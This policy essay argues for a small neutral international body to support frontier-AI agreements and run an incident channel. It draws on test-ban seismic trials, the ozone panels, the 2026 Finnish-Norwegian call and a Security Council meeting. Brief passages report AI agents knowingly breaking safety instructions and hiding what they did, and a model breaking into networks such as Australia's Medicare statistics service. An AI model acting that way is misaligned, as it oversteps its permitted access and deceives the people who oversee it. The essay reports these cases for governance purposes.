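In the late 1970s, governments negotiating the law of the sea disagreed over how much companies should pay to mine the deep seabed. India, speaking for developing countries, proposed an entry fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted none. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a computer model of a mining project. Indian negotiators could see from the model that such a fee, due years before a mine earned anything, would probably stop companies from mining. The Americans, who had mostly heard from mining companies, could see that the industry could afford some fee, and both sides shifted. Negotiators who know only what OpenAI or Alibaba has told them about safeguards would be in much the same position as those Americans. The staff of an embassy-like body could build a shared estimate and publish its assumptions, but they should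 not say which limit or fee is fair.

The definitions in an agreement can determine what each party gives up. The New START nuclear treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Suppose an AI agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, then later trains it further with another 8 × 10²⁵. The developer has kept to the limit if each stage counts separately, but has exceeded it by 60 per cent if they count together. The staff could apply both rules to every recent model and show which companies would exceed the limit under each. Governments would have to choose between the rules.

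By the spring of 1996, the draft of a treaty banning nuclear tests contained more than a thousand sets of square brackets, which mark disputed wording. In May the chairman, Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, proposed his own text without brackets, which gave delegations something to accept or reject. The staff of an AI body could draft such a text if a chair asked, or write three versions of a clause and explain what each would do. They should not circulate a version that nobody requested. A government that disliked it would suspect them of working for a rival, and might then doubt their facts too.

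A country with one AI specialist cannot follow three working groups at once. An AI body could pay for travel, brief delegates in their own language and have an engineer answer their questions overnight. It should give the same answers to any member that asks, and leave advice on what to demand to outside lawyers, because a secretariat that coached Kenya on how to outmanoeuvre the United States would lose the Americans' trust. From about 1990, lawyers at FIELD, a small London organisation, gave island states such advice in the climate talks.

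Verification benefits from rehearsal. In 2009, British and Norwegian officials practised checking the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead at a site in Norway. The Norwegians played a nuclear power called Torland, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium, and the measuring device displayed only yes or no, so that the inspectors learned nothing about the warhead's design. The AI body's staff could organise a similar rehearsal in a data centre, with the owner's consent, and report what the method detected and missed. They could not say whether the method was good enough to rely on, because that depends on how much risk of cheating a government will accept.

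An agreement needs someone to keep its records. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised to declare their most secure laboratories every year, but in most years fewer than half have done so. The convention's support unit, with three or four staff, collects and circulates the declarations but has no mandate to analyse them. An AI secretariat should at least be able to name the members that had not reported and point out figures that contradict each other. It should not announce that a member had broken the agreement, because the accused government would stop sending figures.

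Agreements also go out of date. Treaties are often reviewed every five years, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* that the head of Anthropic said AI could barely write a line of code four years ago and now writes most of his company's code. The body's staff could tell members each year which thresholds no longer made sense, but only the members could change them. If changes require consensus, one member can block them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists on its own.

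### The seismologists who rehearsed a test ban

The best precedent for this kind of help, international scientific work on detecting nuclear tests, began with a failure. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War spent about seven weeks in Geneva designing a worldwide detection network with some 170 stations on land. Within months, data from new underground explosions suggested to American scientists that the network would miss more tests than they had thought. Soviet officials saw the revision as bad faith. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963 but left out underground ones, partly because the Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

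In July 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a permanent Group of Scientific Experts to design a system for exchanging seismic data between countries. The conference told the group not to judge whether the system would be good enough to verify a test ban, so governments that disagreed about the ban could all send seismologists. The group then ran three trials.

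| Trial | Dates | Participants | What they tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 37 countries, 75 stations | Sending short descriptions of each signal over the weather services' telecommunications network |
| Second, main phase | 22 April to 2 June 1991 | 34 countries, 60 stations | Sending full recordings to four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area |
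| Third | From 1 January 1995 | Several dozen countries, joining in stages | Sending data directly from stations to one centre in Arlington, Virginia |

The trials changed the design. Full recordings were politically sensitive in 1984, and the Soviet Union did not propose exchanging them until 1986. In 1991, reconciling the four centres' separate lists of earthquakes and explosions took so much work that the group switched to a single centre. If governments had written four centres into a treaty in 1985, they would have had to amend it to make that change.

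Full negotiations on the ban began in January 1994. India blocked the treaty in Geneva, but the United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to three. The treaty's network of 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations closely followed the design of the third trial. Negotiators added stations that detect low-frequency sound in the air and under water, and stations that sample the air for radioactive particles.

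The treaty is still not in force because several of the 44 named countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and India, have not done so. But a preparatory commission in Vienna has built most of the monitoring system. About nine in ten of its 337 planned facilities are working, and the network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. The first, in October 2006, was small, equivalent to less than a thousand tons of TNT, but more than 20 seismic stations detected it. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada found traces of radioactive xenon. The commission also passes data to tsunami warning centres, which gives governments a second reason to pay for it.

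The commission gives members its data and analysis, but they decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion. It also cannot send inspectors to the site until the treaty enters into force. An embassy-like AI body would have similar limits.

In one respect, an AI trial would be harder than the comparison suggests. An underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries, so seismologists could detect it with their own instruments, without the cooperation of the government or weapons laboratory responsible. A training run sends out no such signal, so an AI trial would need developers to take part, and they could leave if the results embarrassed them.

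### Why the ozone panels achieved more than the climate panel

The IPCC started work in 1988 and published its first assessment in 1990, two years before governments signed the UN's climate convention. Government delegates approve the summary of each assessment line by line. This is slow, but a minister whose officials approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later. The panel also wrote the methods that countries use to count their emissions, and it supplied the conversion rates for comparing methane with carbon dioxide. The climate agreements could hardly work without these methods and rates. Even so, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990.

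The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, has its own expert panels, which must reassess the evidence at least every four years. One panel reviews the atmospheric science. Another, with many engineers from industry, looks at the technology and costs for each use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Electronics companies, for example, cleaned circuit boards with a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) until AT&T and others found substitutes. The panel could tell governments which uses could stop soon and which, such as asthma inhalers, could not yet.

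Members of the protocol could act on this advice quickly, because they can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without ratifying it again. They had first agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved the date up to 1996.

Scientists were not much surer about ozone depletion than about the basic physics of warming. The larger difference was the cost of acting. A few dozen companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. In March 1988, nine days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and an oil company has no comparable substitute to sell. The ozone treaty also banned some trade with countries outside it, and from 1990 its richer members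 paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Part of its success therefore came from money and trade penalties, which an embassy-like body would not have.

Regulating AI is like protecting the ozone layer in some respects and like limiting climate change in others. Frontier developers are few, as CFC makers were, but an AI company has no substitute for a more capable model. A ceiling on training runs would therefore meet the same kind of resistance as limits on fossil fuels. A rule requiring hacking tests to run on machines with no route to the internet would be much more like the ozone rules, because it would cost a developer little and would have prevented some of the break-ins of 2026. The ozone treaty's technology panel is probably the better model for an embassy-like body's staff. The staff could go through an agreement clause by clause and tell negotiators what developers could do within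 six months, what would take longer, and roughly what it would cost.

### The call begun by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published an appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under human control. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), names 22 leaders. They came from 20 countries, according to the press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Two were from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The others included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore.

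Press counts of the signatories differ mainly because the call stayed open for signature. A day later, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Turkish report *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026) counted 26 countries by 25 September and noted that the United States and China had not joined. Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing from the first list.

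The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure every region has access to expertise. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" once models reached certain levels of capability.

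Reports differ on how strong this institution would be. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) described a possible UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, and Perspektif used a Turkish word that can mean either oversight or inspection. The official text mentions no fines, sanctions or right of entry, and does not say who would make testing mandatory. Stubb's description in the Finnish press release is slightly stronger than the English text, since he speaks of monitoring verification instead of enabling it, but he does not mention enforcement either.

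The proposed institution is therefore close to an embassy-like body, except that it would set standards itself. It would decide what developers ought to do, even if it could not make them do it, whereas the staff of an embassy-like body would draft standards for members to adopt. The difference could be small in practice, because ministers without their own experts tend to adopt what the staff have written.

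### The Security Council meeting

Two days after the call, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, briefed the council, as did the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what each asked for. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) adds that Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI. The table matches these requests, and those in the Finnish and Norwegian call, to the seven tasks.

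| Request | Who made it | Task | What an embassy-like body could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common definition or classification of AI incidents | Bengio, Altman | Definitions | Draft it and try it on past incidents |
| Shared reporting of serious incidents | The 22 leaders, Bengio, Altman, Amodei | Record-keeping | Run the system, but not force anyone to report |
| Secure channels for sharing threats and weaknesses | Altman | None of the seven; the incident channel | Run the channel |
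| Common standards for testing models | The 22 leaders, Altman, Amodei | Definitions and draft options | Write drafts for members to adopt |
| Ways to verify commitments | The 22 leaders, Amodei | Trial runs | Organise trials with developers that agree |
| A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Amodei | Draft options | Draft it, with little chance of detecting a breach |
| Access to expertise for every region | The 22 leaders | Help for small delegations | Provide much of it |
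| A meeting of states when a model crosses a capability threshold | The 22 leaders | Review | Call the meeting, if a developer or institute reports the model |
| Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Bengio | Shared facts | Report which methods exist and how well they work |
| Mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did | Delangue | Record-keeping | Store summaries, if national laws required companies to share |
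| Licensing of frontier AI | Bengio | None | Nothing beyond technical advice |

Amodei gave a ban on AI-made biological weapons as an example of a narrow agreement that every country could support. Such a ban would add little to existing law, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids these weapons "whatever their origin or method of production" and requires its members to stop people on their territory from making them. The convention lacks a way to verify compliance. A more useful narrow agreement might commit governments to have every frontier model tested before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons. The body's staff could compare the testers' methods without handling the most dangerous questions.

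Between them, Altman and Amodei asked for standards, reporting and verification, all of which would place some burden on their companies. But Bengio's licensing proposal is the only one in the table under which a government could clearly stop a release. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seem to want to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Negotiators therefore have good reason to want a source of technical advice other than the developers. The companies' motives are not a reason to reject a shared incident scale, since Bengio, who does not sell AI models, also wants one.

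### A first trial

The seismologists started with the data that governments minded sharing least. An AI trial could start with incident reports. Suppose twelve governments and five developers take part for six weeks. The staff send them all the same invented incidents at unannounced times, and each participant classifies the incident, fills in the alert form and sends it. Because the incidents are invented, no developer would have to reveal anything about a real model. If four governments call an incident severe and eight call it minor, the definition needs more work.

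A second trial could have several AI security institutes test the same model. Institutes have run joint tests since November 2024, some led by Singapore, and found that small differences in how they set up a test could change the result. Under an agreement with a capability threshold, one country might therefore find that a model had crossed the threshold while another found that it had not. The staff could write a common procedure, ask each institute to repeat the test using it, and publish how much the results still differed.

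Checking a declared training run is harder. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁶ operations at a site like the one in the earlier example, whose 100,000 chips manage about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second between them. The run should take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

If electricity records show that the site ran at full power for 60 days, the developer would have to explain the other 31. The site might have been serving customers, and the staff would need a way to distinguish that from training without reading customers' messages. A trial in which a willing company secretly did extra training on some days would show how often the staff could tell the difference, but it would not help them find an undeclared second site.

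Others have already asked for parts of this. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister call for small groups of countries to try out regulation across borders together, as financial regulators do. They also want a trust fund to bring poorer countries into the talks, and a formal way for the UN's scientific panel to inform the UN's dialogue on AI before the next session in May. According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. A trial could show how many of them would be able to share those warnings outside working hours.

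### If governments do not want an agreement

Governments could have all of this help and still not sign an agreement. The nuclear powers kept testing throughout the first two seismic trials, and negotiations began only after the Cold War ended. The US Senate rejected the finished treaty in 1999. Few governments can say they lacked scientific advice on climate. A sceptic would conclude that agreements fail because powerful states do not want them, and that a secretariat cannot change that.

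The Security Council meeting also supports the sceptic's view. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he also rejected the idea that rapid progress is a reason to pause, and Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly that month, up from five countries' speeches four years earlier, but it is much easier for countries to talk about AI than to accept limits on it.

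Yet a state that is unwilling to accept one agreement can still be eager for another. In the same month as Kratsios's speech, his government agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, though by mid-November neither had said what should count as an incident. A secretariat could help two governments that have some will to cooperate but have not worked out how.

Governments' willingness to reach agreements also depends on what they believe. Indian and American negotiators changed their positions on seabed mining after they saw the same figures. AI companies say they would slow down if their rivals did. If they are sincere, reliable information about what their rivals are doing might change their behaviour. But Bengio told the Council that the race is a choice and that the companies could slow down now. If he is right, better information would do less. Even in the seabed negotiations,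 shared information did not secure the support of the United States, which voted against the finished treaty in 1982 because of its rules on seabed mining.

The best reply to the sceptic is that people who expect only a short opportunity for a serious AI agreement have the most reason to prepare early. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the main governments become willing to sign one, perhaps after a disaster. The chance that this happens at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Suppose also that their willingness lasts two years, that negotiations take one, and that preparing definitions and ways to verify compliance takes three. Governments that start preparing only once they are willing to sign would need four years in total, and would miss the opportunity. If their willingness lasted ten years, they would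 still reach an agreement, and early preparation would only bring it forward by three years.

Governments may use technical work as an excuse for not negotiating. In 1982 the Reagan administration decided not to resume talks on a test ban, but American seismologists stayed in the expert group, so the government could say that it was still working on the problem. An AI body could make this a little harder by giving each trial a single question and a closing date, and by publishing the answer, although a government that wanted to delay could still ask for another trial.

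Preparation can help governments draft a treaty quickly, as it did with the nuclear accident convention of 1986. In January 1985 the IAEA published non-binding guidelines on which radioactive releases governments should report to their neighbours and what information to share. After Chernobyl, governments suddenly wanted a treaty, and their experts drafted one in about four weeks in the summer of 1986, starting from the guidelines.

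## Who would host, join and pay for the body

The IAEA was able to publish guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents before the Chernobyl disaster because it already had a headquarters in Vienna, more than a hundred member states and a budget. An embassy-like body for AI would have to find a host country, members and funding, and each choice would affect who trusted it.

For practical purposes, a body is neutral if the people who deal with it believe it will not favour anyone. If an engineer at Alibaba thinks that whatever she tells its staff will reach Washington, she will tell them very little, even if she is wrong. A charter can include a commitment to neutrality, but outsiders will judge the body by what they can see, mostly who belongs to it, where its offices are, who works there and who pays for it.

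Hiring for technical skill can conflict with balancing nationalities. A director who hired only the best engineers might end up with a mostly American staff. The UN's scientific panel on AI allows no more than two members of any nationality, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. A staff of 60 could hardly work under that limit, but it might manage with a cap of six people per nationality.

### Four possible hosts

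**The United Nations** General Assembly created two AI institutions by consensus in August 2025. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. They summarise existing research in an annual report and can write shorter briefs between reports, but their mandate excludes military AI. The preliminary report of 1 July 2026 covered seven subjects, from the science of AI to child safety and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel's co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought it would politicise the evidence.

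The second institution, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting that is open to all 193 UN members and makes no rules. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The next session, in New York in May 2027, is the last under the Dialogue's current mandate.

The UN describes the panel as an early-warning system, but its first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, came out on 21 September, two months after OpenAI had told the public. That is quick for a committee of 40 scientists, but too slow to help a hospital with a model loose in its network. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's findings, including the suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

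The panel has no staff near developers either. Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan adviser who helped negotiate both institutions, told Stokel-Walker that AI companies "have failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses AI.

As host, the UN could offer legal protections that most countries already recognise, but it would also bring its internal rivalries. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Oweke, Council on Foreign Relations) describes UN agencies competing for shrinking donations and lobbying governments for larger mandates. Governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the AI panel's secretariat alone, yet that office now coordinates it, with help from two other agencies. António Guterres is also stepping down as secretary-general, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes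 the choice of his successor as critical.

**The network of AI institutes** knows the most about frontier models. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced the new name and Britain's new role as coordinator in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

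The network's members ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, then a third on AI agents. One of the three tests examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The network finished its first guide to good testing practice around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

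But the network is a working arrangement between national offices, and what CAISI learns about OpenAI belongs to the US government. China has never been a member, and AISI does not list the United States among the participants in the third test. *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in November CAISI had no head and the White House was drawing it closer.

The OECD already publishes developers' voluntary reports and has a scheme for classifying AI incidents. China is not one of its 38 members and would not want to share confidential information with it directly. But the OECD's Paris headquarters also houses the secretariat of the Financial Action Task Force, which has its own membership and has included China since 2007. An AI body could copy that arrangement, which would give it an experienced host while keeping its membership separate from the OECD's.

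**The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO)** is the newest of the four. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, and sets it the aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technology as another aim.

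The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries. These add up to 28, so the other is presumably China. Participants in a private policy discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought WAICO was more about appearances than commitments. They also said it had few African participants, which seems inconsistent with the ten African signatories.

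The table scores each host from 0 to 2 on each of the body's three functions. A score of 0 means the host performs none of the function, 1 means it performs part of it, and 2 means it performs most of it.

| Host | Close knowledge of developers | Incident channel | Support for agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | 0 | 0 | 1: shared evidence and a place to meet |
| Network of AI institutes | 1: strong in some members, but national | 0 | 1: common test methods |
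| OECD | 1: voluntary reports | 0 | 2: definitions, reporting, reviews, mostly for its own members |
| WAICO | 0 | 0 | 0 so far |

None of them runs an incident channel between governments and developers. A channel would also be the easiest function to add without a dispute over responsibilities, since no agency would lose any of its work. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that the UN should leave to countries what they can do themselves and concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as monitoring AI incidents.

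### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* quotes the American objection that the panel was "an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". A month before the vote, President Trump had ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

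Yet his government also runs an international AI coalition, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by June. Jacob Helberg, the official responsible, called it "very flexible" and "a two-way street" in IANS's *AI security* (2026). The United States also wrote the General Assembly's first resolution on AI and has agreed to an incident line with China. It seems to object mainly to giving the UN authority over AI and to heavy regulation, which it says would stifle breakthroughs. A small body outside the UN with no power to regulate would avoid both objections, though Congress might still decline to pay for it.

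President Xi said in Shanghai that AI should be a "symphony of global collaboration" rather than a "solo performance" by one country, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. China also asked the UN panel to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue". CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presents WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. Through WAICO, China also gains influence and customers for its models, much as Pax Silica helps American suppliers. Beijing would probably accept a technical body that treated it as an equal and refuse one that grew out of an American alliance.

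Shanghai and Washington are poor places for a headquarters. Geneva is the obvious choice, because most governments already have diplomats there and Switzerland will hold an AI summit in the city in June 2027. Singapore could also host the body, since it has good relations with both China and the United States and its AI institute has led joint tests.

Kazakhstan is a less obvious candidate to host the body. It signed the WAICO agreement and joined Pax Silica within a month of each other, and it already stores a reserve of nuclear fuel for the IAEA. But it borders Russia and China, and American officials may consider that too close.

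Geneva's time zone is also an advantage. With offices there, in California and in China, duty officers working from nine to five would cover all but an hour or two of every weekday, with little need for night shifts. The arrangement would need a host state agreement with each country, and any of the three governments could break it.

### Three possible memberships

The basic argument for universal membership is that a model released in California can be running in Barbados the same afternoon. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from the General Assembly and Security Council meetings that September. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister said that Africa must have a stake in the rules, and Türkiye's president called for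 a UN convention. Pakistan's foreign minister took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

These governments want different things. Nigeria's vice-president, delivering his president's speech, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Argentina's president promised not to regulate in advance. Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo spoke mainly about a widening divide in access to AI.

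The organisers of the Geneva Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before the event. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A body with 193 members would therefore face constant pressure to spend its money on training courses and computing power. In many countries, those might do more good than an incident channel, but other organisations can provide them, and a staff of 60 could not do both jobs well.

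A **group of willing states** could start sooner. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call are the natural founders, since they already roughly agree on what they want and not all of them are rich. But they could not give the body access to a frontier developer. American companies might voluntarily sign contracts with it if their government did not object, but Chinese companies would almost certainly wait for their government's permission. Developing countries might also see the body as a club that had written the rules before inviting them.

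In a third version, **only states that host frontier developers** could join, which for now means the United States and China. The fewest people would see secrets, and the two governments could act without waiting for others. But they are already setting up their own line of communication, so the body would add little beyond a neutral staff. Australia, whose Medicare statistics service an OpenAI model entered, would have no right to a warning, and Mottley's complaint would apply in full.

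The strongest case is for the willing states to go first, provided they build the body for a larger membership. Countries that join later should get the same rights as the founders, and no member should be able to veto a warning. The founders could start with the incident channel and common definitions, which a victim's government can use even if the developer's government does not join. They should also reserve seats on the governing board for each region, including two that stay empty until the United States and China want them.

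### Conflicts of interest

An institution is captured when it serves one of its members, or those it is meant to watch, instead of its whole membership. The UN panel has faced suspicions of capture since its first months. Its members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. But in July 2026 Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named four donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that four of the panel's 40 members worked mainly for large American technology companies.

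On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the panel had assessed. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest only after Byline Times investigated.

Ties of this kind don't prove bias. The panel had criticized OpenAI only four days earlier, in its brief on the Hugging Face break-in. It blamed a neglect of basic cybersecurity and warned that current training methods can lead AI agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

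Money and careers can also affect which subjects a panel studies. Tucker and colleagues asked why the preliminary report gave so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, priorities that match the research of some of the panel's best-known members. The emphasis may be scientifically justified, but readers could not check because the panel had not explained how it ranked its subjects.

Governments can also create conflicts of interest. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the panel's members, citing a possible conflict involving an expert whom Russia had nominated.

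The shortage of experts makes these problems worse. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, writes that Yoshua Bengio chaired a report on AI safety for the British government, joined the board of a research programme, and leads a project that the programme funds. Mila, the institute Bengio founded, also received a £720,000 British contract without competition, partly because of his role as chair. Kahl complains that each role can be proper on its own while nobody visibly checks how the roles affect one another.

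An embassy-like body would need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than a panel that summarises published research, because its staff would see rival companies' secrets. Tucker and colleagues describe several existing systems, including the European Medicines Agency's searchable public database of its experts' declarations of interests and the climate panel's standing committee, which reviews declarations in confidence. The body should use both for its director, board and senior staff, and let the committee remove people from a case.

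The hardest problem would be staff who own shares in AI developers. Engineers who leave a developer often keep stock in it, which may be most of what they own. Assigning them to work with a different developer would not help much, since someone with a large holding in OpenAI also gains when Anthropic is in trouble. The body should require staff to sell their shares in every AI developer before they start, even though it will lose some good candidates. It should also bar staff, for a year or two after they leave, from working for any developer they dealt with.

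### A budget for 60 people

The incident channel needs about 11 officers to keep two on duty at all times. An officer who works 40 hours a week and is away for a fifth of the year covers an average of 32 of the week's 168 hours, so two posts require 168 × 2 ÷ 32 = 10.5 officers. This example also includes 24 engineers near developers, eight security specialists, 12 people supporting agreements, and five in management and law. The unit costs are assumptions.

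| Item | Basis | Cost per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and security specialists | 32 people at $350,000, including pensions and allowances | 11.2 |
| Other staff | 28 people at $200,000 | 5.6 |
| Three offices | Rent, guards, rooms for confidential work | 4.0 |
| Secure systems | Signing devices, encrypted links, hired hackers to test them | 6.0 |
| Model testing | Computing and outside specialists | 8.0 |
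| Travel, interpreters, trials, help for small delegations | | 4.0 |
| Reserve | 10 per cent of the above | 3.9 |
| **Total** | | **42.7** |

This comes to about $710,000 per employee, which is high. The International Seabed Authority in Jamaica has around 50 staff and has recently cost about $11 million a year, or $220,000 per employee. The OPCW has about 500 staff and spends somewhat over €80 million, or roughly €160,000 per employee. The nuclear test ban commission in Vienna is closer, at about $430,000 per employee, because it also pays for a worldwide network of monitoring stations.

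Excluding testing, secure systems and their share of the reserve, the AI body would cost about $455,000 per employee. That is still twice the Seabed Authority's figure, mostly because AI engineers are expensive and three small offices cost more than one large one. Paying the engineers and security specialists the same as everyone else would save $4.8 million, but few people able to judge a frontier model would apply.

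Britain's national institute alone started with a larger yearly budget than the whole body would have. The body would therefore have to rely on national institutes for most test results and use its own modest testing budget to check the surprising ones.

### Whose money

**States** are the safest source of money, as long as none pays too large a share. The United States owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and China about 20 per cent. A fifth of the AI body's costs would be $8.5 million a year, slightly more than the cost of all 24 engineers near developers. If each country paid that much, either government could threaten to end most of the body's field work by withholding its payment after a report it disliked. If every state's share were capped at 10 per cent, and the United States and China paid the maximum, the other 38 members of a 40-member body would have to pay about $34 million,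 an average of $900,000 each. Rich members would have to pay more than the average so that poor ones could pay very little. At the UN's minimum rate of 0.001 per cent, the smallest countries would owe $427 a year.

Governments also pay late. Under the UN Charter, a country that falls two full years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The AI body could adopt this mild penalty, but a reserve large enough to cover a full year's costs would protect it better.

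Eight developers could easily afford the whole budget, which would be $5.3 million each if they split it equally. The European Medicines Agency gets about nine-tenths of its income from fees that drug companies pay, so a regulator can take company money without ruining its reputation. But those fees are compulsory, and a drug company needs the agency's approval to sell its products. A developer that contributed voluntarily to the AI body could stop paying whenever the body's staff asked an awkward question. Governments could remove that threat by collecting a levy from developers under national law and passing it on, although the US Congress and the Chinese government would both have to agree to one.

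Foundations can act fastest, since one could rent an office and hire a dozen people while governments were still negotiating the founding treaty. But much of the private money for AI safety comes from people who made their fortunes in technology, and some of them have invested in the developers that the body would visit. Foundation grants also tend to last only a few years.

A foundation could reasonably pay for the first trials or for delegates' travel, as long as the body published the gift's amount and terms and gave the donor no say in what staff examined. The foundation should not pay the salaries of people who read developers' files. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the UN panel pool contributions so that nobody can link a donor to a particular piece of work. The AI body could do the same with any gift it accepted.
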